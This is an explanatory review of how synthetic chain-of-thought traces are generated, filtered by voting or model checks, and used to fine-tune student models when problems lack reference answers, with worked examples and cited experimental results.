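# Synthetic reasoning traces for problems without reference answers: how they are made, checked and used in fine-tuning

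## What is a synthetic reasoning trace, and why might its problem lack a reference answer?

A synthetic reasoning trace is a step-by-step solution to a problem, written by a language model rather than a person. It is also called a chain of thought. Developers collect these traces, sometimes by the million, and train other models to imitate them. This is one of the main ways of making "reasoning models", which work through a problem in text before they answer it. A model's solution can be wrong. If someone has recorded the correct answer, a developer can discard the solutions that don't match it. Many problems have no recorded answer, so the developer needs either another reason to trust a trace or a reason to think that the errors do little damage.

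*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem that asks how much a family spends if it orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four entrees at 20 dollars each, then tips 20% of the total. Google's model PaLM-540B wrote, in essence, that the entrees cost 4 × 20 = 80 dollars, the appetizer brings the bill to 90, and the tip brings it to 90 × 1.2 = 108. The steps are the trace and 108 is the final answer. On another attempt, the model took 20% of the entrees alone, added the 16 dollars to 80, left out the appetizer and answered 96. A third attempt calculated the tip separately, as 18 dollars, and also reached 108.

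Current traces are much longer than this. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the small model Qwen3-4B solved mathematics problems in its "thinking" mode, its traces averaged 9,062 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and contained many words like "wait" and "alternatively".

### Teacher, student and loss

The model that writes the traces is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The teacher is usually the stronger model. For example, Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on traces from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 5.0% to 33.4%. But a model can also learn from its own solutions, which *Shape of Thought* (2025) calls self-distillation.

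The standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and SFT adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ until the tokens of the given trace become more probable. For a problem $x$ and a trace with its final answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$, the loss to minimise is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_N \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{N-1})$$

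Each term is the penalty for one token, given the problem and the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this sum over all traces in the training set. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student already gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the trace is correct. If the training set contains the trace that ends in 96, the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to leave out the appetizer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for a token $v$ as $p_v - 1$ if $v$ is the token in the trace, and $p_v$ if it is not. So training raises the score of the written token, right or wrong, and gives no extra weight to the few tokens that decide whether the solution works. It also lowers the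 scores of all other tokens, including equally good alternatives. For example, a student inclined to compute the 18-dollar tip first will learn from the first trace above to multiply by 1.2 instead. *RASFT* (2026) criticizes SFT for this, since the given solution is only one possible path.

A wrong trace is rarely wrong throughout, though. Yu and colleagues print two solutions to the product 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 ··· 2008/2004. Both cancel neighbouring terms. One gets the correct answer, 502, while the other starts its index at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. SFT on the second solution trains the student on the correct steps as well as the mistake. How much the mistake harms the student has to be tested, and in their experiments it did surprisingly little harm.

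A student model can be trained to copy only part of a trace. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training examples in which a critique and a revision follow a wrong first answer. Its method drops the wrong answer's tokens from the loss, so the student sees them as context but does not learn to write them. This only works if the answer has already been identified as wrong.

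### Filtering with an answer key, and without one

A reference answer is an answer known independently of the models. When a problem has one, the usual filter is rejection sampling, which means drawing several solutions and keeping those that pass a check, in this case that the final answer matches the reference. This can remove more than half of the solutions. Yu and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition-style problems, and 25,778 of the 48,000 ended in a wrong answer. The filter checks only the final answer, so the solutions it keeps may still contain wrong steps. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses *correct* in this limited sense, to mean that a trace leads to the right answer.

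A problem may lack a reference answer for several reasons. The most mundane is that nobody wrote the answer down where a developer could find it. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, gathered 540,000 mathematics problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums. They were able to extract answers from the forum discussions for 190,000 of these problems, but not for another 90,000.

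The remaining 260,000 began as proof problems, which ask only for a proof and so have no final answer to compare. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) leaves the theorem-proving problems of one olympiad collection out of its tests for this reason. It also drops problems from another collection whose recorded answer describes a family of solutions, such as all integers with a certain kind of prime factor, because a program cannot easily match such an answer. Moshkov and colleagues instead had a model rewrite each proof problem as a question with a final answer. Nobody has recorded the answers to these rewritten questions, so nearly two thirds of their dataset ended up without a reference answer.

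Problems that a model invents also start without reference answers. Huang and colleagues gave PaLM a few real GSM8K questions in random order and let it continue the list. It wrote new questions without answers, and nothing guaranteed that each was solvable.

In programming, the reference is a set of tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs, because two correct programs can look completely different. A coding task without tests therefore lacks a reference, just as a word problem without an answer does. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained models on 9,168 coding questions and about 79,000 mathematics and science questions, using no tests or reference answers. They discarded the solutions that came with the questions to study the case where answers are too expensive or unavailable.

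Some problems have no reference answer because nobody knows the answer. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites and selected 500 hard ones, each at least two years old and with no replies. They built automatic checks for candidate answers but acknowledged that such checks "are often wrong". To find out how often, they had to run the checks on other questions with known answers. The error rate of any substitute for an answer key can only be measured on problems that have a key, and one has to hope that it carries over to problems without one.

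### From known answers to voted ones

The idea of training on answers that nobody has confirmed took shape over three papers in 2022.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) still relied on known answers, both to filter traces and to provide hints. It starts with a few worked examples and a large set of questions that have answers but no reasoning. The model attempts every question, and the traces that reach the known answer go into a training set. The original model trains on that set, and the improved version attempts the questions again. Problems the model keeps failing would otherwise add nothing to the training set, so the procedure gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks it for a justification, and then deletes the hint from the training example. With this procedure, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared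 with 60.0% when it was trained to give answers directly.

The filter accepted some traces with poor reasoning. With five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time, even if the steps behind it are poor. Zelikman and colleagues also found traces that reached the right option merely by asserting that it had the property in the question. They suggested that a majority vote over many attempts might replace the known answer, but did not test this.

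The vote itself came from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method involves no training. It samples many traces for one problem, ignores the steps, and returns the most common final answer, even if that answer has less than half of the attempts:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

In the vote on the restaurant bill, 108 beats 96 by two to one. Voting relies on the assumption that sound reasoning, however varied, tends to converge on one answer, while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per problem, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs final answers that a program can classify as the same or different, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not essays or proofs.

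Huang and colleagues took questions without answers, had PaLM-540B write 32 traces for each, and fine-tuned the model on all the traces that reached the most common final answer. This voted answer is a pseudo-label, meaning an answer that models produced and that training treats as a reference. They note that it is "not necessarily a correct answer". Fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly what the original model achieved with voting. With voting, the fine-tuned model reached 82.1%. Fine-tuning on questions that PaLM had invented raised single-attempt accuracy less, to 66.2%.

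The traces mattered, since training on the voted answers alone, without the steps, reached only 61.6%. On the GSM8K training questions, which have known answers, voted answers with more supporting attempts were more often right, so wrong ones tended to add fewer traces to the training set. This finding comes from one model on grade-school arithmetic and may not hold where many attempts make the same mistake.

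Later work built on the recipe. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and rewards each attempt that matches the current vote. Moshkov and colleagues used the vote for the 350,000 problems in their dataset that had no recorded answer.

### Three meanings of "consistency"

Papers in this field use "consistency" for at least three properties, and each can be present when the answer is wrong.

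The first is agreement between attempts, meaning the share of attempts at a problem that give the most common final answer. In the restaurant bill example, it is two thirds. High agreement rules out scattered mistakes but not shared ones. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves the fairly intuitive point that high agreement is misleading only when most attempts give the same wrong answer. This can happen even across different models. On one chemistry question in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ per mole, where the reference answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. The models shared a convention about units, which a vote among them could not have revealed.

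The second is agreement between a trace's steps and its own answer. *TrAC* (2026) gives an example in which the steps reach x − 2 = 8, so x should be 10, but the model returns 8. One test for such mismatches is to hide the final answer, have a model continue from the steps, and see whether it reaches the same answer. Agreement doesn't show that the steps are true. *SAIL-RL* (2025) instructs its checking model to count reasoning that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then answers 3 as consistent. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) sets out to produce traces that lead faithfully to a given *wrong* answer, and uses the hidden-answer test to confirm that they do.

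*Beg to Differ* (2025) separates the four possible cases, which look like this for the restaurant bill:

| Final answer | Do the steps support it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Steps reach 108, answer is 108 |
| Right | No | Steps reach 96, answer is 108 |
| Wrong | Yes | Steps reach 96, answer is 96 |
| Wrong | No | Steps reach 108, answer is 90 |

Rejection sampling with a reference answer keeps the first two rows. Checking the steps against the answer keeps the first and third. Using both keeps only the first row, where two errors in the steps may still have cancelled out.

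The third meaning is uniformity across a training set, or whether its traces share a style, a format and an approach to problems. Uniform traces can all be wrong, as they would be if the teacher always left the appetizer off the bill. Developers still have a reason to care about uniformity. In the experiments behind *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, students that learned from a mixture of teachers scored lower than those that learned from the best single teacher. The report's explanation, that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted, is a hypothesis, and the comparison measured the students' scores rather than the correctness of the traces.

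## How do stronger models produce the traces?

A developer first needs problems for the teacher to solve, often hundreds of thousands of them. The developer can collect them, as Moshkov and colleagues did from a forum, or generate them with a model. Either way, the developer then typically removes broken problems and any that appear in the tests later used to evaluate the student, runs the teacher on the rest, and discards outputs that were cut off or are in the wrong format. After that, the developer may check the answers.

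### From raw problems to usable traces

Developers usually look for broken problems by asking another model whether each one can be solved. *FLAMES* (2025), a comparison of ways to build synthetic mathematics data, used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for this. It notes that such filters may also remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones. A small model that fails to solve a problem can't easily tell whether the problem is hard or impossible.

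The pipeline behind *NaturalReasoning* (2025), a dataset of 2.8 million questions, first drops near-copies by estimating how many words each pair of questions has in common. It then removes questions that share 13 consecutive words with a question from one of several well-known tests, which eliminated only 0.026% of the dataset. Both steps compare wording, so a thoroughly rephrased test question would pass.

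The teacher needs to attempt each problem several times if the developer plans to use voting or rejection sampling, but one attempt is enough if the developer plans to keep every trace.

The last step removes truncated and malformed traces with the same check. A trace that hits the length limit stops before it reaches a final answer, so a program can discard every mathematics trace without a final answer in the expected format and every programming trace without runnable code. This check doesn't test whether the answer is right, but some developers filter no further.

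### PromptCoT 2.0: inventing the problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, trained a model to invent competition problems in mathematics and programming. The model starts from a short list of concepts, such as the properties of a cube and the perimeter of a polygon. It then writes a rationale, which explains step by step how a teacher might design a problem from these concepts, and then the problem. It writes the rationale first because models that go straight from concepts to a problem often leave the problem underspecified.

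With $c$ for the concepts, $z$ for the rationale and $x$ for the problem, the probability of a problem is

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, c)\, p(z \mid c)$$

The sum runs over every possible rationale, so it can't be computed. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a second model, which is given the concepts and a finished problem and writes a rationale that could have led from the concepts to the problem. For the initial training of both models, they took 9,221 programming problems and 6,365 mathematics problems from existing collections and had four language models annotate them with concepts and rationales.

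The two models then improve each other through expectation-maximization, a standard method for training with a hidden variable (here, the rationale). In the expectation step, the rationale model writes eight rationales for each existing problem, and the problem generator scores them:

$$R(c, x, z) = \log p(x \mid z, c) + \log p(z \mid c)$$

The first term is high if the rationale makes this problem easy to predict, and the second is high if it follows naturally from the concepts. The rationale model trains on the best of the eight rationales. In the maximization step, it writes a new rationale for each problem, and the generator trains to produce that rationale and the problem from the concepts alone. The steps alternate until the models stop improving. Without this loop, the final student scored 69.8% instead of 73.1% on AIME 2024, a US high-school competition.

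Neither term of the score measures whether a problem has a solution. This does little harm during training, when the problems come from existing collections. But the trained generator writes new problems, and its training did not reward it for making them solvable.

Zhao and colleagues generated about 3.6 million mathematics problems and 1.2 million programming problems this way. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, set to medium reasoning effort. They applied only the format filter described above and did not check the answers. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows its pass@1, the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, after training on different datasets.

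| Training problems | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | – | – | 12.8 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| Invented, PromptCoT 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.77 million | 73.1 | 65.6 | 53.4 |
| Moshkov and colleagues' mathematics dataset | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.92 million | 73.3 | 58.1 | 9.7 |
| OpenThoughts3, partly invented | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.20 million | 52.3 | 37.3 | 22.2 |

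So a student can improve greatly by training on traces whose answers nobody has checked. Nobody ran a comparison with the wrong traces removed, so we don't know how much better it would have done with a check. We also can't tell from the table whether invented problems are better than collected ones, because the second and third rows have different teachers and the second and fourth differ in size.

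The same project did check answers in a different kind of training, in which stronger models learned from their own attempts. The mathematics problems came with answers chosen by vote, and the invented programming problems came with tests written by a model.

### Problems with no right answer

Zhao and colleagues also compared two models' answers to gauge how hard their problems were. On a sample of 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached the same final answer as GPT-OSS-120B only 18.5% of the time, the lowest rate among five datasets, which they take as a sign of difficulty. But the rate would also be low if GPT-OSS-120B had often been wrong, or if many of the problems were broken.

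One of the examples they print has no right answer. The problem is to find the largest possible perimeter of the polygon formed when a plane cuts a cube with edge length 1 without passing through any of its vertices. The rationale compares a square cut, with perimeter 4, to a regular hexagon, with perimeter 3√2 ≈ 4.24, and gives 3√2 as the answer. However, the plane x + y = 1.01 also misses every vertex, and it cuts the cube in a rectangle with a perimeter of about 4.80. Moving the plane closer to x + y = 1 brings the perimeter as close as one likes to 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.83, but the perimeter can't reach that value because the plane x + y = 1 itself passes through four vertices. There is therefore no largest perimeter.

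A problem like this is called ill-posed. The filter accepts either 3√2 or 2 + 2√2 from the teacher if the answer is in the expected format. Sampling the teacher again doesn't help, because the question itself is flawed.

Problems can also be ill-posed in simpler ways. The restaurant problem would have no answer if it left out the price of the appetizer, and it would contradict itself if it also stated that the four entrees cost 90 dollars in total. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, had five models write 10,000 mathematics questions and asked trained experts to label a selection. Of the 848 flawed questions in the final set, 300 had contradictory conditions, 171 had an impossible condition, such as a negative area, and 115 lacked necessary information. The rest had language errors or stray instructions, sometimes including the answer. Flawed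 questions made up 40% of the set, but only because the selection favoured suspicious questions. In the raw output of general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, the share was below 30%.

Many of the questions are still flawed. The proposed filter splits each question into its separate conditions and its goal, then checks, in order, for stray instructions, language errors, impossible conditions, contradictions and missing information. On the labelled set, its F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, was 15 percentage points higher than that of a model asked only whether the question was correct.

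*Arrows of Math Reasoning Data Synthesis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a higher figure, a 40% error rate in a random sample from existing synthetic datasets. This figure measures the correctness of the data in general, not the share of ill-posed questions.

### Questions from web text and answers from a second model

One way to reduce the risk is to base each question on human-written text. For *NaturalReasoning*, a language model rated web documents to find those with sophisticated reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then wrote a new, self-contained question from each one and checked whether the document supported a correct answer. The documents did so for 81.68% of the questions, leaving about 18%, or roughly half a million, without a reference answer.

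Even when a question has a reference answer, a program often can't use it. About half of all the questions have reference answers of ten words or more, typically a short summary or useful clues from the document, and only about 31% have shorter ones.

The questions were useful for distillation anyway. DeepSeek-R1 generated one trace for each of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained on these traces, apparently without filtering by answer. Llama's average score on three science and mathematics tests rose from 66.0% to 75.9%, and with 100,000 questions it reached 78.9%.

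*CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead split the work between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 listed topics in eight subjects and wrote PhD-level problems on them, each with an answer. GPT-5 and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, then checked that each problem was clear and its answer correct, and a problem stayed only if both approved. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open model, received each problem without its answer and wrote the trace. The trace was eligible for SFT if it reached GPT-5's answer; otherwise, the problem and its answer could still be used for reinforcement learning.

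The resulting dataset had 9,225 problems, with traces averaging about 11,000 words. After SFT on the matching traces, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 improved from 81.6% to 86.5% on AIME 2024 and from 65.8% to 68.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 81.0% to 79.8%.

The answers in this dataset are pseudo-labels, because models both wrote and approved them. Support from two different model families gives some assurance about the surviving traces, but GPT-5 checked its own output in the first round. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the checking models may share biases with the generators, and they did no large-scale human evaluation.

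### Teachers that hide their reasoning

GPT-5 wrote the problems and answers in *CHIMERA*, but it couldn't supply the traces because OpenAI doesn't give users the model's full reasoning. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* that closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini now typically return a final response and at most a brief summary of the reasoning. They see this as a defence against distillation. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) says the companies cite safety and intellectual property as their reasons. Researchers have found ways to extract the hidden text, but Wang points out that this breaks the providers' terms of service.

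A developer can train a student on a closed model's final responses alone, but these leave out most of the reasoning. Alternatively, the developer can reconstruct a trace by giving another model the question and the response and having it write the missing reasoning. The hints in *STaR* were an early version of this, in which the model was shown an answer and had to justify it.

Simply asking for such a justification can produce harmful training data, even when every answer is right. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for 935 mathematics problems. For the first set it was given only the problem, and for the second it was also given the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives there. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained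 a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems the gap was 27 points.

Traces written with the answer shown tended to state it early and argue towards it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47% of them, compared with 27% of the others. The student learned to do the same, which doesn't help when no answer is provided. It also failed more often to finish within the length limit. Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it scored about 94%.

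Telling the model not to mention the answer does not reliably keep the answer from shaping the trace. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that this instruction reduced the overlap in wording but strengthened the answer's influence on how the trace unfolded. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

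### Training a model to write the missing trace

Two methods from late 2026 train a model specifically to reconstruct reasoning traces, using genuine traces as examples. They differ in whose reasoning the model is meant to imitate.

Wang's method, TraceForge, imitates the student's own model family:

1. A Qwen model, the generator, trains on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, whose traces are visible. It sees everything except the trace, including the answer, and learns to write the trace.
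2. A second model, the critic, trains on 10,000 pairs of a genuine and a generated trace and learns to tell them apart. It has to be at least as large as the generator, since a smaller critic learned superficial shortcuts.
3. The two then compete for five rounds. Generated traces that fool the critic become training data for the critic. Those that don't are used to train the generator to prefer the genuine trace.
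4. To build the student's training set, the generator receives a stronger teacher's questions and answers and writes four candidate traces for each. The critic picks one.

GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Genuine Qwen traces averaged 0.66, generated ones 0.68, and those picked by the critic 0.82. These scores measure how closely a trace resembles Qwen's, not whether it is correct. The picked traces scored higher than the genuine ones, which suggests that the critic favours traces that are unusually typical of the Qwen family.

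The main test used 5,000 examples of programming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for which the original traces were available. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base was trained on the original traces and another on TraceForge's, with the same questions and answers. The copy trained on TraceForge's traces scored higher on both programming benchmarks, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+. Wang suspects a student model learns more easily from a familiar style.

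The evidence for this is thin. Each result comes from a single training run, and the score on HumanEval+ of the copy trained on the original traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then rose to 64.6% during training. With swings that large, a final gap of less than four points means little. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints. The paper has a single author and promotes an online service that supplies such traces.

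Shen and colleagues instead try to match the teacher, whichever model it is, from its final responses. Their method is called Final-Output Preference Learning (FOPL):

1. Four open models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen families) solve the same 500 programming problems, giving a genuine trace and a final response each time.
2. Each of the four models then sees a problem with one of these final responses and writes an imitation of the missing trace. This gives 16 imitations per problem.
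3. Each imitation is paired with the genuine trace for the same response. After incomplete cases drop out, 433 problems and 6,928 pairs remain.
4. The small model Qwen3-4B trains on the pairs and learns to favour the genuine trace.
5. The trained model writes traces for new questions and responses, without being told which model the response came from.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization. Let $p$ be the prompt with the question and response, $z^+$ the genuine trace and $z^-$ the imitation. For any trace $z$, this difference measures how much training has raised its log-probability:

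$$g(z) = \log R_\theta(z \mid p) - \log R_0(z \mid p)$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the model in training and $R_0$ a frozen copy of the model as it started. The loss for one pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(z^+) - g(z^-))}\right)$$

with the constant $\beta$ set to 0.1. The loss falls as the genuine trace gains probability relative to the imitation. Ordinary SFT on the same genuine traces worked less well. With DeepSeek's responses, the final student scored 48.7% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K after SFT reconstruction and 57.9% after FOPL.

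In a test on a closed model, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The student scored 27.2% on GSM8K before training, 42.8% after training on the responses alone, and 51.8% with reconstructed traces added. The corresponding scores on MATH-500 were 15.0%, 23.4% and 29.8%.

Open teachers also allowed a comparison between reconstructed traces and the originals. Across four teachers and three tests of mathematics and science, students trained on the reconstructed traces scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, each based on a single run. However, for three of the four teachers, students trained on the original traces responded safely to harmful requests more often.

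These results are consistent with the findings of Lee and colleagues, whose student could already solve 95% of the MATH-500 problems and therefore had much more room to get worse than to improve. A student that starts at 15% can gain even from flawed traces. In the same experiments, students trained on traces from models that were only prompted to reconstruct the reasoning usually did worse than students trained on FOPL's traces.

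### What a reconstructed trace records

A reconstructed trace contains the teacher's answer because the model that wrote it was given that answer. It may also preserve some of the teacher's style or approach. Shen and colleagues had a judge compare each genuine trace with two reconstructions, one based on that teacher's own response and one on another teacher's response with the same final answer. The judge favoured the reconstruction based on the teacher's own response in 57% to 65% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The final response therefore holds some weak clues to how the teacher reasons.

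The trace is a reconstruction, not a record of how the teacher reached its answer, as Shen and colleagues state in their ethics note. They add that a student's higher accuracy doesn't show that anyone has recovered the original reasoning. If the teacher tried two wrong approaches first, or was unsure at the end, the trace can reflect this only if the final response hints at it. Wang notes that even a genuine trace may not reveal the computation that produced the answer.

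For problems without reference answers, reconstructing the reasoning removes one source of evidence. When a teacher reasons its way to an answer, a sound argument is some reason to believe the answer, but a reconstruction starts from the answer. If a closed model had answered 3√2 to the cube problem, the generator would have had to write a natural-looking derivation of 3√2, and a student would have learned from it.

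## When can the most common answer replace a missing one?

Moshkov and colleagues released OpenMathReasoning, their dataset of forum problems, in April 2025. For the 350,000 problems without a recorded answer, they treated the most common answer among all available attempts as correct. The attempts, up to 32 per problem, came from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A third model compared each attempt's final answer with the recorded answer, or with the most common one if none was recorded. The researchers discarded attempts that didn't match, which reduced the total from 5.2 million to 3.2 million.

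This filter removes wrong solutions when the problem has a recorded answer, but when the answer was chosen by vote, it removes all solutions that differ from the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the filter removes every correct solution. Moshkov and colleagues mention no minimum level of agreement, so an answer reached in 5 of 32 attempts could be treated as correct if no other answer was more common.

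The main text of their paper doesn't report how often the voted answers were right. The developers could have estimated this by also holding votes on the 190,000 problems with recorded answers and comparing the results. The closest evidence is the teachers' scores on competition and exam problems. DeepSeek-R1's vote over 64 attempts was right on 86.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, 59.2% of the problems from HMMT (a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students), and 11.4% of the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The reliability of a voted answer therefore probably depends heavily on the problem. The team gives no reason for leaving the rewritten proof problems out of the training data for the competition entry that gave the paper its title.

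### What more attempts do to a vote

Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a model's attempt at problem $x$ ends in answer $a$. Over many independent attempts, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. If $a^*(x)$ is the right answer, the accuracy of voting over a set of problems approaches

$$\Pr_x\left[\arg\max_a p(a \mid x) = a^*(x)\right]$$

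The number of attempts doesn't appear in this limit, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the modal ceiling.

The right answer can be the most common one even when its probability is low, as long as each wrong answer is less likely. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a right answer that appears in only 20% of attempts but is still the most common, because the answers in the other 80% all differ from one another.

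Now take a problem where the right answer has probability 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the remaining 0.20 scatters over many rare answers. After $N$ attempts, the right answer's lead over its rival has mean $-0.1N$ and variance $(0.35 + 0.45 - 0.1^2)N = 0.79N$. The lead is roughly normally distributed for large $N$, so the chance that the right answer wins is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.1N}{\sqrt{0.79N}}\right) \approx \Phi\left(-0.1125\sqrt{N}\right)$$

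where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With ties broken at random, this gives:

| Attempts | Vote is right | Right answer appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 32 | 26% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 13% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | over 99.99% |

A single attempt is more likely to be right here than a vote among 32. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves, without the normal approximation, that the right answer wins with probability below $e^{-N(\sqrt{0.45}-\sqrt{0.35})^2} \approx e^{-0.0063N}$. This bound is 82% for 32 attempts, which is too high to be informative, but it is below 0.2% by 1,000 attempts. If the two probabilities were swapped, extra attempts would help as quickly as they hurt here. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) accordingly describes voting as an amplifier of the leading answer.

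Bay and Yearick compared this theory with a published log of 256 attempts by the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts, so more than half of the vote's successes depended on the wrong answers differing from one another. The gap was smaller for a somewhat larger model on easier problems. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's vote levelled off at 87%, although with 10,000 attempts the right answer appeared for practically every problem.

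### Mistakes that attempts and models share

A model's wrong answers seem more likely to match when it reasons at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, over five benchmarks and 74,944 attempts. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This hurt voting less than it suggests, because reasoning also shrank, by a factor of 2.7, the set of problems on which the vote could make a difference.

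Giving more weight to confident attempts didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model beat the plain vote after statistical correction. One popular measure of confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, tended to be higher for correct answers when reasoning was off, but higher for wrong answers when it was on.

A developer can also pool attempts from several models, as Moshkov and colleagues did with two. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and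 mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Pooling the two best available teachers therefore gives a less independent check than it would if their errors were unrelated.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Its actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, where all 37 models chose the same wrong option.

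A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. If the errors of $n$ voters have an average pairwise correlation $\rho$, the voters are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a correlation of about 0.39 among nine models that served as judges, which makes the nine worth about two.

The leaderboard figures come from multiple-choice tests, where there are only a few possible wrong answers. Wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can vary more. Models can still make the same mistake on an open question, as when four models all gave 1900 kJ per mole for the same chemistry question.

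### The problems a model is unsure about

A developer with no answer key would benefit most if the vote worked on hard problems, since a model has less to learn from easy ones. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how well the vote works on hard problems. Qwen3-4B attempted each of 29,434 mathematics problems eight times with its thinking mode off, so it did not produce a long reasoning trace before the solution. The problems had reference answers, which Chen and colleagues used only to check the vote.

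Over the whole set, 9% of the problems had no answer that appeared in at least half of the attempts. On the other 91%, the most common answer was right 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues then singled out the 9,218 problems on which at most six of the eight attempts agreed. Of these uncertain problems, 28% had no answer that appeared in at least half of the attempts, and on the rest the most common answer was right only 69% of the time.

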